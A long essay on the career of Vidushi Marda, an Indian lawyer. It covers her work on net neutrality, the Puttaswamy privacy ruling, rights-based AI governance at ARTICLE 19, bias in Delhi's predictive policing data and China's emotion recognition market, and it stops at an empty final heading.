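# Vidushi Marda: career and work in AI governance

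## Legal training and early digital rights work in India

Vidushi Marda is an Indian lawyer and researcher who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on human rights. She started out in digital rights, which concerns how human rights such as privacy and free expression apply to digital technology. Her first post in the field was at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a research organisation in Bengaluru. She then moved to ARTICLE 19, a UK-based human rights organisation that defends freedom of expression and information. More recently she joined the AI Collaborative, which works on AI governance, and became a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment backed by about 30 governments.

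Her public profiles list her posts but seldom date them, so some of the order below comes from comparing profiles. The Social Science Research Council's page *Vidushi Marda* lists her as a senior programme officer at ARTICLE 19 and a steering committee member at REAL ML, a nonprofit that turns research on algorithmic accountability into public-interest interventions. Data & Society's *Vidushi Marda*, which seems to be later, describes her as REAL ML's co-executive director. The outline below ends before her present roles and gives a year only where a publication establishes it.

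| Organisation | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Internet and Society | Programme officer | In post by July 2015; still posting work in May 2017 |
| ARTICLE 19 | Digital programme officer, later senior programme officer | There by 2018 |
| DATACTIVE, University of Amsterdam | Research associate | Alongside ARTICLE 19; no years given |
| Carnegie India | Nonresident research analyst | Alongside ARTICLE 19; since ended |
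| REAL ML | Steering committee member, later co-executive director | No years given |

Her degree has no public date either. Carnegie India's *Vidushi Marda* lists it as a B.A. LL.B. (Hons) from Christ University, which is also in Bengaluru. Students in India enter this integrated degree straight from school, study arts subjects and law together for five years, and graduate with the qualification they need to practise as advocates.

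### Network neutrality and internet governance at CIS

The Centre for Internet and Society's author page, *Vidushi Marda*, gives her fields as internet governance, freedom of expression, privacy and openness. It adds that she took a particular interest in network neutrality and in how algorithms affect the information people consume. Dean Jackson, who interviewed her for a *Forum Q&A* at the US National Endowment for Democracy, also mentions big data and access to knowledge. (Access to knowledge is the campaign to loosen copyright, patent and similar rules where they keep people from information they need.)

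When she arrived, there was active debate over network neutrality, the principle that a company carrying internet traffic should treat all of it alike, without blocking, slowing or favouring particular sites. In 2015 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) held a consultation on "over-the-top" services, meaning apps such as WhatsApp and Skype that carry calls and messages over a data connection and so compete with phone companies' own services. CIS made a submission, and its policy director Pranesh Prakash (2015) wrote the background paper, *Regulatory Perspectives on Net Neutrality*, with assistance from Marda and a research volunteer, Tarun Krishnakumar. Prakash opened with a Hindi phrase for the necessities of life (food, clothing and shelter) and added broadband to it. National telecom policy already described connectivity as a basic necessity, like education and health. Prakash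 argued that India needed neutrality rules, but in a form that avoided over-regulation. Finding that form is difficult because operators have legitimate reasons to manage congestion on their networks, and a ban on every difference in treatment would prohibit that too.

The argument soon narrowed to price. Facebook was promoting Free Basics, a service that let people open a limited set of websites without paying for data. The case for it was that people who could not afford data would get some access. Critics objected that a company would be choosing which part of the internet poor people saw, and that any site outside the free set would start at a disadvantage. *Internet governance as 'ideology in practice'*, a scholarly account of the controversy, describes it as a contest between market-directed and social-justice ideas of what access means, and reports over 2.4 million submissions to the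 regulator, TRAI. Marda posted two instalments of a CIS series on the public debate over "differential pricing" on 27 January 2016, and TRAI banned discriminatory data tariffs the following month. Given the number of submissions, no share of that decision can sensibly be attributed to Marda, a programme officer who had assisted on one paper and posted instalments of a series.

Her other large subject at CIS was control of the internet's address system. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names and numerical addresses worldwide. Until the end of September 2016, it did the central part of that job, known as the IANA functions, under a contract with the US government. When the contract lapsed, many people celebrated the "IANA transition" as the internet's move from American to global stewardship. The items Marda posted that autumn were much more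 critical. One headline compared the transition to the emperor's new clothes, and another said it left "much to be desired". The objection, stated in a November headline, was that the internet's core resources are a global public good and cannot stay subject to one country's jurisdiction. ICANN is a California corporation, so it was still subject to American courts and law after the contract ended. Defenders of the arrangement reasonably replied that the new powers for holding ICANN's board to account were built on California non-profit law, and that moving the corporation would have meant starting that work again.

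(Her author page is a better guide to her subjects than to her individual authorship. Several items on it are submissions in the Centre's name, including comments on ICANN's draft by-laws in May 2016 and on the renewal of the agreement for the .net domain a year later.)

One post from June 2016 described a UN report on freedom of expression and the private sector as "a significant step forward". The report was by the Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert who answers to the Human Rights Council. Human rights law developed around how states treat people, but this report dealt with the conduct of companies. Within two years, platforms would become Marda's own research topic.

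### The *Puttaswamy* ruling and her place in it

The Supreme Court of India cited Marda's work in its ruling on the right to privacy, as nearly every profile of her mentions. The citation's significance depends on what the court had to decide.

The case grew out of Aadhaar, a government database of identity and biometric information meant to cover every Indian. As Amber Sinha recounts in *The Fundamental Right to Privacy*, K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired High Court judge, petitioned the Supreme Court in 2012. He objected that the project had no basis in legislation (Parliament passed an Aadhaar Act only in 2016) and violated fundamental rights. In July 2015 the Attorney General, Mukul Rohatgi, responded that the Constitution guarantees no right to privacy. He relied on two old decisions, *M.P. Sharma v. Satish Chandra*, by eight judges in 1954, and *Kharak Singh v. State of Uttar Pradesh*, by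 six judges in the early 1960s. The court had upheld a right to privacy many times since then, but always in smaller benches, and a smaller bench in India cannot overrule a larger one.

In August 2015 the judges hearing the Aadhaar case referred the question to a larger bench, and it eventually reached a bench of nine. Those nine judges had to decide whether the two older cases ruled out a fundamental right to privacy, and whether the later decisions in favour of one were correct.

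On 24 August 2017 all nine judges held that the right to privacy exists. They placed it in Article 21 of the Constitution, which protects life and personal liberty, and also throughout Part III, the chapter on fundamental rights. In its statement on the ruling, the Centre for Internet and Society explained that, because the right sits in both places, a measure that limits privacy may have to pass more than the Article 21 tests. If the loss of privacy also damages another right, as when surveillance makes people afraid to speak, the measure must pass the tests for that right too. The reference to the judges covered only the question of law, and the validity of Aadhaar was left for a later hearing.

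The judges wrote six opinions in *Justice K S Puttaswamy (Retd.) versus Union of India*. In his, Justice S. A. Bobde pointed out that *M.P. Sharma* concerned a search of a company and the constitutional bar on forcing people to testify against themselves, so the eight judges never considered whether Article 21 contains a right to privacy. In *Kharak Singh* the majority struck down a police regulation that allowed night visits to people's homes, and Bobde thought they could have done so only by treating privacy as part of personal liberty, whatever else they wrote. Also, from 1970 onwards the court had come to read fundamental rights as overlapping, whereas the judges in 1954 had treated each one separately.

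Rohatgi's successor, K. K. Venugopal, made the government's fallback argument that privacy was at best a common law right, the kind a person enforces against a neighbour in an ordinary court. Bobde replied that the same interest can be both a common law right and a fundamental right. Its content is the same in both forms, but they differ in who owes the duty and where the injured person can seek a remedy. He added that the state may restrict the right for a sufficiently compelling interest.

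Nothing in this chain of reasoning calls for research on Islamic law, which is what Marda had contributed. Her paper with Bhairav Acharya, *Identifying Aspects of Privacy in Islamic Law*, appears in footnote 46 of a 547-page judgment, next to a companion paper on Hindu law. The footnote offers the pair "illustratively", as "two interesting articles tracing the origin of privacy" in the two traditions. (The court cited a different article by Acharya, on the parts of privacy in India, much further on.)

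The companion paper, *Locating Constructs of Privacy within Classical Hindu Law* (Ashesh and Acharya, 2014), set out to displace the notion that privacy is an inherently Western concept and the product of a modernist legal system. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Fundamental Right to Privacy*, a retrospective four years after the ruling, describes the Islamic-law paper in the same terms and credits the essays with having "dispelled this notion". The Centre is assessing its own research, but on the narrow point its assessment seems fair, because if jurists working within Hindu and Islamic law had rules protecting the home and private correspondence, the idea of privacy did not arrive in India with the British or the Americans.

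Governance Now, an Indian public affairs magazine, went further and presented the CIS research as disproving the claim that India is not a particularly private nation. Papers of this kind can't support that conclusion. Rules in old texts are evidence of what jurists thought proper. They don't measure how much people in India value privacy today or settle what India's constitution, which took effect in 1950, guarantees.

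Bobde made the same historical argument in his opinion without citing Marda and Acharya. He cited the *Arthashastra*, an ancient treatise on statecraft, for its ban on entering another person's house without consent, and the Hadith, the recorded sayings and acts of Muhammad, for its disapproval of reading other people's letters. For the Islamic rule against peering into houses, he cited A. A. Maududi's *Human Rights in Islam* (1982). He treated these examples as a descriptive claim about civilised societies and made the normative case separately, from dignity and liberty. Sinha's analysis of the sources of the right similarly emphasises the Preamble's commitment to dignity, Article 21, the rest of Part III, and India's obligations under international human rights treaties. The holding would be the same without footnote 46. The court used Marda's paper as background on where ideas of privacy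 come from, which is a respectable use of legal history, but the paper did not shape the law.

### Platforms and the "fake news" debate

After CIS, while working at ARTICLE 19, Marda was also a research associate at DATACTIVE, a University of Amsterdam project on the politics of data led by the media scholar Stefania Milan. There she studied content regulation as private platforms grew more dominant.

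Marda and Milan took this up in *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2018), at the height of the alarm about "fake news", when governments were drafting laws and platforms were rewriting their own rules. Germany, for example, had just passed an act that threatened large platforms with heavy fines if they failed to remove manifestly unlawful posts quickly. A company that can be fined for leaving a post up, but not for taking one down, will tend to remove lawful speech as well.

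For the paper, Marda and Milan consulted experts from universities, civil society, governments and industry on the various proposals, from legislation to self-regulation by the companies, and compared where the experts diverged. According to a 2019 summary on paranjoy.in, *Wisdom of the crowd*, the countries under study were India, Brazil and Germany, three democracies that had already adopted measures against misinformation. Marda and Milan also asked whether the "multistakeholder" model of internet governance had the "procedural fitness" to handle disputes over platform moderation. Under that model, used by bodies like ICANN, governments, companies, engineers and civil society take part in the same process. They recommended changes to the design of such forums to make debate more constructive and inclusive.

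They called the exercise a "truncated" consultation. Its method is also limited, because asking experts about a law can bring out their objections and disagreements but cannot establish whether the law reduced false information or how much legitimate speech it removed.

By then Marda's interest in platforms was extending to machine learning, which she described in the interview with Jackson as the use of large amounts of data to make statistical inferences. Calls for transparency usually concern how an algorithm works, but Marda said she also wanted to know when such a system was being used on her. She asked of Facebook's newsfeed, "how do I know what I'm not seeing?"

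She also saw a gap in Indian privacy law. The Information Technology Act has a provision on what people can do when someone leaks or hacks their "sensitive personal data", so it protects a category of information. But a machine learning system can infer sensitive facts from data that is already public, and the person concerned has no control over this.

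## Legal and policy analysis of AI at ARTICLE 19

Marda worked in the digital team at ARTICLE 19 on the legal and ethical problems that arise when algorithms make decisions about people. The organisation has campaigned from London since 1987 and is named after the article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that protects freedom of opinion and expression, including the freedom to seek information.

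She probably joined ARTICLE 19 between May 2017, when she was still at CIS, and April 2018, when it published a report with her as primary author. She was a digital programme officer when Jackson interviewed her about that report. Later, as a senior programme officer, she led research on machine learning and human rights, according to the Social Science Research Council. Her departure is harder to date because the heading of the Council's page already calls her an "Independent Lawyer and Researcher".

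### Human rights in technical standards

Some of her work took place at ICANN and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which developed the Wi-Fi standard. According to Carnegie India, her aim there was to strengthen human rights considerations in internet infrastructure.

A free-expression group has reason to go to such places because engineers and companies make decisions there that affect everyone's rights. For years, ICANN's rules made the companies that sell domain names publish each owner's name and address. No parliament had voted for this requirement, which endangered any dissident who ran a website. Marda also thought that courts and fines would always come too late. She told Jackson that technology moves faster than law, so people need to design it to respect human rights, and standards are one of the few points where an outsider can influence a design before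 companies build it.

By 2018 ARTICLE 19 co-chaired several working groups in an IEEE initiative to write technical standards that embed ethics in AI systems. It had also joined the Partnership on AI, a forum that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Facebook and IBM set up. It is unclear from the profiles how much of this work Marda did herself. Companies can usually ignore a standard, and a rights group that takes part lends the process some credibility even when it loses the argument. Marda accepted that risk and wanted civil society and companies to work together as peers, though she also said that civil society had yet to decide which kind of engagement was useful.

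### The 2018 report on privacy and free expression

The report Jackson asked her about was ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International's *Privacy and Freedom of Expression in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It deals with "narrow" AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task, and mostly with machine learning. The two organisations argued that the main problems lay in AI's everyday uses and that talk of a super-intelligent machine drew attention and money away from them. They put general AI "at the very least, decades away", which now looks much too confident, but their complaint about priorities doesn't depend on that date. People already took special care over AI in "safety-critical" systems such as electricity grids, and the two organisations wanted similar care wherever AI could damage human rights.

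Some of the harms they described come from collecting data, before anyone uses it to make a decision. Household devices record people who never agreed to it. Companies often remove names from datasets, but people may still be identifiable. In a French study from 2015, knowing two of the apps on a person's phone was enough to pick out 75% of users, and knowing four was enough for 95%. This is a problem for data protection law, which covers only data about identifiable people. Surveillance also discourages speech, because people change their behaviour when they think someone is watching. The two groups reported that machine learning had identified about 69% of protesters who wore caps and scarves over their faces. That figure deserves some caution, because their footnote cites a newspaper article about a Russian face-recognition app, and any such rate depends on the photographs and on how many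 people the system has to choose between.

Other harms come from how the data is used. The gap Marda saw in Indian privacy law also exists elsewhere. Strict rules on medical records offer little protection if an insurer can estimate someone's health from browsing history. Lenders, employers and landlords may then rely on scores built from such estimates. On social media, a moderation system trained on too little of a minority group's slang may delete the group's ordinary conversation. A user who wants to challenge the deletion in court can usually rely only on contract law, and the platform's terms often require the case to be heard in California.

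Marda gave Jackson the example of applications that claim to predict a person's mood from how they type, a prediction that could affect an insurance or credit assessment. Her word "claim" improves on the report, which assumes that software can make this prediction. If the software is wrong, the person loses some privacy and also has a false record to dispute.

The two organisations applied a test from international human rights law to all these cases. A state may restrict free expression or privacy only if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. Police who want to scan faces at a demonstration would need a law that allows it and an aim such as preventing violence. They would also have to show that no less intrusive measure would achieve that aim. Under this test, the organisations rejected mass surveillance as disproportionate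 but accepted that targeted surveillance can sometimes be justified.

In the interview, Marda said that things can go wrong first in the design choice, then in data collection, and then in the statistical model, which depends on both. For example, if a government wants software to measure the public mood on social media, someone has to tell the computer what to look for, which may be a name, a race or a religion. An auditor who examines only the finished model does not review that design choice, which is the most important one.

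Marda's wish to know when a system is being used on her also has a practical side. If a lender uses a loan applicant's Facebook data without saying so, the applicant has no reason to ask how the model works and doesn't know there is anything to appeal. Disclosure of use therefore has to come first, and it is also the easier demand to meet. An applicant might learn nothing from the published inner workings of a complicated model, and Marda conceded that greater transparency is "not always desirable or even possible". She put more weight on explanations that people can understand and question.

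The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, went part of the way. It requires organisations to tell people about certain automated decisions and the logic behind them. But its general prohibition covers only decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, which leaves room to argue about cases where an employee signs off on the computer's answer. (Draft guidance from European regulators said that a token human would not count.)

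Her profiles also say that the House of Lords committee on AI and the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, David Kaye, cited her work, but they don't identify which work. ARTICLE 19 sent the Lords committee a submission on 6 September 2017, and the committee published its report, *AI in the UK*, on 16 April 2018. The joint report came out a week later, on 23 April, according to a Statewatch (2018) notice of the same title. The committee therefore can't have cited the published joint report, and is more likely to have cited the submission. The joint report is a more plausible source for the UN citation, because *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (Kaye, 2018) covered much the same subjects later that year. The citations suggest that officials had read her work, but don't show that they took its advice.

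### A framework for Indian AI policy

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy in India* (2018), an article for the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions A*, Marda examined her own country's AI plans. A report by a commerce ministry task force had picked out ten sectors for AI, including farming, finance and national security, and a national strategy presented India as a "garage" for AI applications. Both documents mention ethics, but *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), an international survey that Marda co-wrote, found that neither engages meaningfully with fundamental rights, fairness or the limits of data-driven decisions. India also had no general data protection law at the time.

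Marda objected that governments in India and elsewhere were encouraging AI first and considering its limitations afterwards. She argued that policymakers should consider the technical limitations while they are still writing the policy, and let the social and ethical problems that follow from them shape the policy's goals. She organised this analysis by dividing machine learning into data, model and application stages.

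Credit scoring illustrates this. At the data stage, a lender's records show whether past borrowers repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have. If its managers spent years refusing a particular caste, the records contain almost no evidence that members of that caste would have been good customers. At the model stage, developers decide what counts as a bad loan and which facts to use as signs of reliability. They may delete caste from the data but leave in a home address that reveals it. At the application stage, the bank might use the score to send some files to a loan officer or to reject people automatically, and the same model will do more damage if the rejections are automatic. A government that considers this early can require lenders to explain refusals or wait for better records, and both are harder once banks have bought their systems.

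(In the interview Marda began with design, while the article's list ends with application. The two fit together easily, since someone has to choose a purpose before gathering data, and someone has to put the finished model to use.)

The framework is more useful for raising questions than for answering them. A loan officer can also be prejudiced, so the useful comparison is often between a flawed model and a flawed person. Going through the three stages doesn't establish which treats applicants worse.

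In the article, Marda also called for civil society to have an equal role in India's debate, because it is often closest to the people AI systems affect. India's task force had no civil society members. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, her introduction to the journal's special issue, Cath summarises Marda as showing that the debate concentrated on the government's and industry's goals of innovation and growth.

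### The case for rights law over ethics principles

By 2019 companies and governments were publishing many sets of ethics principles for AI. ARTICLE 19's *Governance with teeth* (2019) argues that these weren't enough. It names no individual author but cites two of Marda's papers. Marda shared its position. Her publication list on csauthors.net includes *Leap of FATE* (2020), on human rights as a "complementary framework" for AI.

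ARTICLE 19 argued that nobody can enforce ethics principles, because companies write them in general terms, judge their own compliance, and owe nothing to the people they harm if they don't comply. It pointed to an experiment in which researchers told software engineers to consider their profession's code of ethics and saw no effect on their work. It also cited Google, which published AI principles after its staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to improve drone targeting. Within a year, Google appointed an ethics board that, in ARTICLE 19's view, included people at odds with those principles, then dissolved it days later after another outcry.

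The Google case also suggests that protest can force change faster than a court would. Protest got rid of the board in days, and Google also said it would end its work on Maven. But this kind of enforcement depends on having employees or journalists with influence over the company, and people subjected to a surveillance system rarely have them.

ARTICLE 19 made a related criticism of technical research on fairness, accountability and transparency. Critics had pressed IBM and Amazon to make facial recognition equally accurate for different racial groups. A company could do this and still sell a tool that helps police track a community they have always watched too closely. Fairness research of this sort improves the system, but human rights law also covers whether the police should be using it. This seems to me the most persuasive part of the case, because it doesn't depend on enforcement.

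The claim about enforcement is strong for governments, because human rights treaties bind states, but much weaker for companies. For business, ARTICLE 19 relied on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should check for harm and provide remedies. These principles are not legally binding, so a company that ignores them faces legal consequences only where national law imposes them. The Guiding Principles do set out more exactly who owes what to whom, and a company's critics can use that even without going to court.

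Rights law is also general and slow. Even the successful *Puttaswamy* case took five years, and by then the Aadhaar database was in use across India. Marda didn't dispute the slowness. Her answer was to build rights into technology from the start, the same idea that took her to the IEEE, and ARTICLE 19 similarly asked for human rights impact assessments and continuous audits. These would catch some problems earlier, but someone still has to make companies carry them out, so this approach works only alongside legislation.

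ARTICLE 19 answered the charge of generality by saying that courts have spent decades working out how to limit one right for the sake of another, and that this experience could guide trade-offs in AI. It can guide some of them. Police and judges can use the three-part test to argue about face scanning, but the test is less help to a developer choosing between definitions of fairness. A lender might want a given score to mean the same chance of repayment in two groups, and also want good borrowers to get the same average score in both groups, and bad borrowers to do so too. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that no score can meet all three conditions when the groups repay at different rates, unless it predicts perfectly. Discrimination law can require the lender to justify the definition it chooses, but doesn't usually specify which one to use.

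ARTICLE 19 also cited New York City's task force on automated decision systems, which had respected scientists and principles of equity and accountability. A year later, the task force could not do its job because it had no power to investigate the systems. ARTICLE 19 took this as a failure of the fairness approach, but the city had created the task force by law, and legislation without powers of investigation can be as ineffective as a company's principles.

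### The shortage of evidence

Nearly all of this work consisted of reading laws, policies and other people's research. Such reading can show that a statute leaves inferred data unprotected, or that a company's principles contain no complaints procedure, and anyone can check these findings against the same documents. Other methods are needed to measure how often a moderation system deletes lawful speech, or to learn whether police officers act on their software's output.

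*Governance with teeth* gives an example of local activists documenting effects of content moderation that could not be learned from Facebook's terms of service. Before the 2017 military attacks on the Rohingya in Myanmar, they gathered evidence that Facebook was automatically censoring "kalar", a slur for Rohingya Muslims. People who were discussing the slur or trying to stop its use had their posts removed, while those who meant it as an insult changed the spelling.

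Marda told Jackson that the same complaint, "we don't have enough evidence," came up early in meetings with governments, companies and other campaigners. She said people might worry about AI in Malaysia but could do little without knowing exactly how it had been applied there. The joint report had already asked civil society to collect case studies from around the world. Marda later did some of that work herself, inside Delhi's police and on China's market for emotion recognition.

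## Field research on Delhi's police and China's emotion recognition market

In 2015 Delhi Police and a research institute of India's space agency began developing the Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System (CMAPS). SFLC.in's *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India* describes it as a web application for every police station in the city, with live maps of crime hotspots, patterns of criminal behaviour and analysis of suspects. CMAPS is an example of predictive policing, which uses past or live data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it.

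Marda studied the data behind CMAPS with the sociologist Shivangi Narayan, then a PhD candidate at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi. They presented their paper, *Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System*, at a computer science conference in Barcelona in January 2020. According to Analytics India Magazine's interview about the paper, *In Conversation With Vidushi Marda, Senior Programme Officer at ARTICLE-19*, she was also affiliated at the time with Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, and belonged to an expert group on data and AI at UN Global Pulse, a UN innovation unit.

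### Access to the Delhi police

India's Right to Information Act has broad exceptions for law enforcement, so outsiders can learn little about a police system by filing requests. Marda and Narayan spent time inside the force instead. Narayan describes some of her 2017 fieldwork in The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*. She talked to police officers and the staff who answered calls to 100, then the police emergency number. The two researchers also had contact with the company that supplies the mapping software.

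Marda said they had hoped for datasets, models and outcomes. Once inside, they decided to start earlier, with how the police create their data. They studied the Digital Mapping Division, whose staff mapped crime hotspots manually. CMAPS would build on this work. The study therefore covers the data used to make predictions and doesn't test any predictions.

They later defended this method in a comment for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, "On the importance of ethnographic methods in AI research" (2021). Ethnographers spend time with the people they study and watch what they do. An auditor who receives a finished dataset can check it for errors but can't see a call to the police that someone decided not to record.

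### From an emergency call to a point on the map

When a woman in an informal settlement calls the police on 100 because a man is harassing her, the call taker writes down the details and chooses a category of event. Call takers told Narayan that "posh areas" don't call the number, that people in poor areas are always fighting with each other, and that harassment complaints are more about women teaching men a lesson. Marda told Analytics India Magazine that staff took calls from poorer people less seriously and often judged a crime against a woman by whether she was "at fault", for example because she was out with a male friend. The call taker might therefore record the woman's call as a quarrel or not treat it as legitimate.

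The call taker also has to record the incident's location. The police used a poor address database, which caused the most trouble for people without standard addresses, such as those in temporary settlements. Location errors matter a great deal because the map is meant to show where crime happens.

Officers then go to the scene. Police staff said callers often ask them to *rafa dafa* the matter, a Hindi expression for burying it. If the officers agree, or refuse to take the complaint, nobody files a First Information Report, the document that opens a criminal investigation in India. The mapping staff use these reports as well as calls, and Marda said people in the institution also decide which offences are worth plotting.

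If the incident is still in the data after all this, it appears on the map as a dot. The map uses the same colours and icons for rich and poor areas, and the reader can't see the reasons behind a dot. A common way to forecast hotspots from such a map is to assign each dot a risk that falls with distance and time. The program adds up the risk from all the dots and marks the areas with the highest totals. It can't distinguish a quiet street from one where nobody recorded the calls.

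Marda and Narayan sorted the problems into historical, representational and measurement bias. Historical bias comes from past practices, as when police have long watched one community more closely than others. Representational bias means some people appear in the data too often or too rarely. Measurement bias arises when the data poorly reflect what they are meant to measure, as when harassment is recorded as a "quarrel".

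These biases can distort the map in opposite directions. Suppose a poor district and a rich one each have 100 thefts, and residents call the police about 80 in the poor district and 40 in the rich one. If call takers record every call, the poor district looks twice as dangerous. If they dismiss half the calls from the poor district, the two look identical, and if they dismiss more than half, the poor district looks safer and may get too little help. Narayan wrote that the statistics feature more poor than rich residents, but working out how much each bias distorts the map would require the call records and an independent measure of crime, such as a survey of victims.

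One of Narayan's conversations suggests that a more accurate map wouldn't be enough. An officer blamed crime on "Muslim areas", and she pointed out that his own recent maps showed almost no crime there. He replied, "What would they have to steal in their own areas?" and said that the residents went out to rob richer areas. He took the lack of crime on the map as confirmation of his suspicion, just as he would have taken a cluster of dots.

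### The case for abandoning predictive policing

Marda told Analytics India Magazine that predictive policing is "not worth pursuing the optimization game". She wanted police to abandon it and adopt "more thoughtful and deliberate policing practices". Forecasts assume that past crime patterns reliably predict future ones, but police records partly reflect whom officers suspected and whom they believed. The software removes context that might have made a reader cautious, and officers treat the result as objective.

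She also warned that such systems would repeat past discrimination. The best-known mechanism is a feedback loop, in which police patrol an area heavily, find more crime there because they are looking, and use those findings to justify more patrols. Kristian Lum and William Isaac, whose work she recommended, demonstrated it in 2016 with drug offences in Oakland, California. The loop is probably weaker in Delhi's call data than it would be in records of offences that officers discover themselves, because residents call whether or not a patrol is nearby.

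The police argue that predictive systems are efficient because a force has limited patrols and crime tends to cluster. There is good evidence for part of this. Anthony Braga and colleagues reviewed 65 studies in 2019, mostly from the United States, and found that concentrating police on known hotspots usually reduced crime without just moving it nearby. But police can do this with an ordinary map of recent crime, so the finding doesn't show that a predictive system adds anything. It is also little evidence of what would happen in a city with Delhi's records.

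Vats (2022), in *Building the case for restricted use of predictive policing tools in India*, accepts that current tools have serious limitations but argues for restricting them rather than abandoning them.

The Delhi study strongly supports a narrower conclusion than Marda's, that the police shouldn't build forecasts on these records as they are. Whether they should abandon forecasting altogether also depends on what would replace it. Officers told Narayan that they watch a boy from a poor family who turns up with a new motorbike, and one insisted that nothing beats local knowledge. Without a map, patrols might rely on that kind of knowledge, which reflects the same prejudices and leaves less of a record to check. Marda proposed first changing how police attribute criminality to people and communities. That would improve policing with or without software, but it is much harder than cancelling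 a contract.

The study has the usual limits of research in one institution. Remarks by call takers are good evidence of attitudes that exist in the control room, but not of how often they change a record, and other Indian forces may handle calls differently. Research of another kind can fill some of the gaps. For Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *The use of facial recognition technology for policing in Delhi*, researchers compared the populations that the city's police stations cover and looked at where the cameras are. They concluded that the uneven distribution of both was likely to expose some groups to more surveillance. This approach needs no access to the police, though it can't explain what officers are thinking. (Marda opposed that technology too. She called it "an invasive and inefficient tool" in the title of a 2019 article for *The Hindu*.)

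Narayan continued the work in a book, *Predictive Policing and The Construction of The 'Criminal'*. Meanwhile, the databases have grown, and CMAPS also takes in data from the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network & Systems, which links police records across India. Aapti Institute's *Collecting Data Constructing the Criminal* (2025) describes how this network gave state forces a common dataset for testing predictive policing, and how a newer system will connect it to prison records and other databases. A mistake in one police station's records can therefore spread much further than it could in 2017. There still seems to be no published evaluation of how CMAPS has affected patrols or crime in Delhi.

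### China's market for emotion recognition

Marda's next large study, *Emotional Entanglement* (ARTICLE 19, 2021), was about emotion recognition, technology said to infer what a person is feeling from the face, voice, body or physiological signals. She did the study with Shazeda Ahmed, then a PhD candidate at the University of California, Berkeley. Participants in a 2020 REAL ML workshop commented on drafts.

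This was research from documents. Marda and Ahmed searched two Chinese academic databases and a company directory that listed 19 firms under emotion recognition. They chose eight of those firms because their products fitted the three uses they wanted to study. Articles about the eight led them to 19 more, for a total of 27, and they then searched Chinese-language news for all of them. (Ahmed's "around 30 companies", which Taipei Times (2021) quoted, is a rounded version of this number.)

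Marda and Ahmed favoured companies with credible sources and named customers, though they kept a few that may have closed. The 27 companies are neither a complete list nor a random sample. Much of the evidence comes from marketing and local news, which are more reliable on what companies promise than on what they have installed. For instance, Alpha Hawkeye ran pilots at railway stations and airports, but it was unclear whether all of them included emotion recognition or some only matched faces.

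They first examined public security. Companies offered "early warning" systems that scan crowds, closer monitoring of people who have already attracted attention, and tools for interrogation. According to a local news story, the authorities at Yiwu railway station caught 153 "criminals" in a year with Alpha Hawkeye's system. The most prominent offence was having two identity cards, which is far less serious than the terrorism such products are supposed to prevent. Another company, Xinktech, wanted to build the "AlphaGo of interrogation", after the program that beat the world's best Go players. Its software tracks 68 points on a suspect's face and sorts the results into eight emotions.

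Most emotion recognition products for cars monitored the driver for anger or tiredness. When a reporter tested a Great Wall Motors car, it classified him as angry and played livelier music. The insurer Ping An demonstrated a system that predicts driving risk from small facial movements. Four highway researchers proposed scanning drivers at toll booths for signs that they were about to leave without paying, though Marda and Ahmed found no indication that anyone had tried this.

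Education was the third use, and 11 companies sold systems that measure pupils' attention. The best-documented case is Hangzhou No. 11 school, which launched a classroom system with the camera maker Hikvision in May 2018. The vice principal said pupils were adapting their behaviour to it. He conceded that it might mark a sick child with her head on the desk as inattentive, and suggested that the school nurse keep a list of exceptions. By spring 2019 the school had stopped assessing facial expressions, but the system still scored behaviour. Pupils and students who used such systems mostly reported distrust, anxiety or indifference.

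### The scientific argument and the promise of better accuracy

Marda and Ahmed rejected three assumptions behind these products: that people everywhere express emotions with the same facial movements, that software can uncover a person's emotional state from those movements, and that the results are reliable enough for decisions about people.

The first two come largely from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued from the 1960s onwards that some expressions are universal and that very brief "micro-expressions" reveal hidden feelings. Later researchers found that the people he tested had been given hints about the right answers by the way he ran his studies. A 2019 review of about 1,000 papers, led by Lisa Feldman Barrett, concluded that reading inner states from facial movements alone, without context, is "at best incomplete" and at worst has no validity. Some scholars still defend a "minimum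 universality", in which culture modifies a basic set of expressions. ARTICLE 19 calls the field "pseudoscientific", which goes further than Barrett's review, since the review allows that faces may carry some information.

Companies and other supporters reply that the technology will improve. Miaodong, a startup, reported that the accuracy of its interrogation software rose from 50% to 80% after police gave it archived videos.

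Training a system on faces from more places may help with the first assumption, and some Chinese firms wanted datasets of "Chinese faces" for this reason. These datasets might not cover all of China's 56 officially recognised ethnic groups, and people within one culture also differ.

The second assumption is a harder problem because a developer needs correct answers to train on. Xinktech worked with police officers to label over 2,000 hours of video. A system trained this way learns to predict what an officer would say about a face, so its accuracy score may only measure how often it agrees with the officer. In Delhi, the call taker's judgement similarly becomes a dot on the map. Adding heart rate or voice data can help a system detect stress, but an innocent suspect in a police station is also under stress. *How emotion recognition software strengthens dictatorships and threatens democracies*,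 published by OpenGlobalRights, cites the scholar Kate Crawford's comparison with the polygraph, which has the same problem.

How reliable the results need to be depends on the use. A car that plays the wrong song does little harm. Finding rare attackers in a crowd is much harder. Chen Wei of the vendor Taigusys said technology could have prevented an attack in Guangxi in which a security guard stabbed 41 people (Taipei Times, 2021). If a station screened a million travellers, ten of whom planned violence, a system that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag about ten attackers and 10,000 innocent people. For even half of the flagged people to be dangerous, the false alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000, and the vendors claim nothing close to that.

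### The human rights argument for a ban

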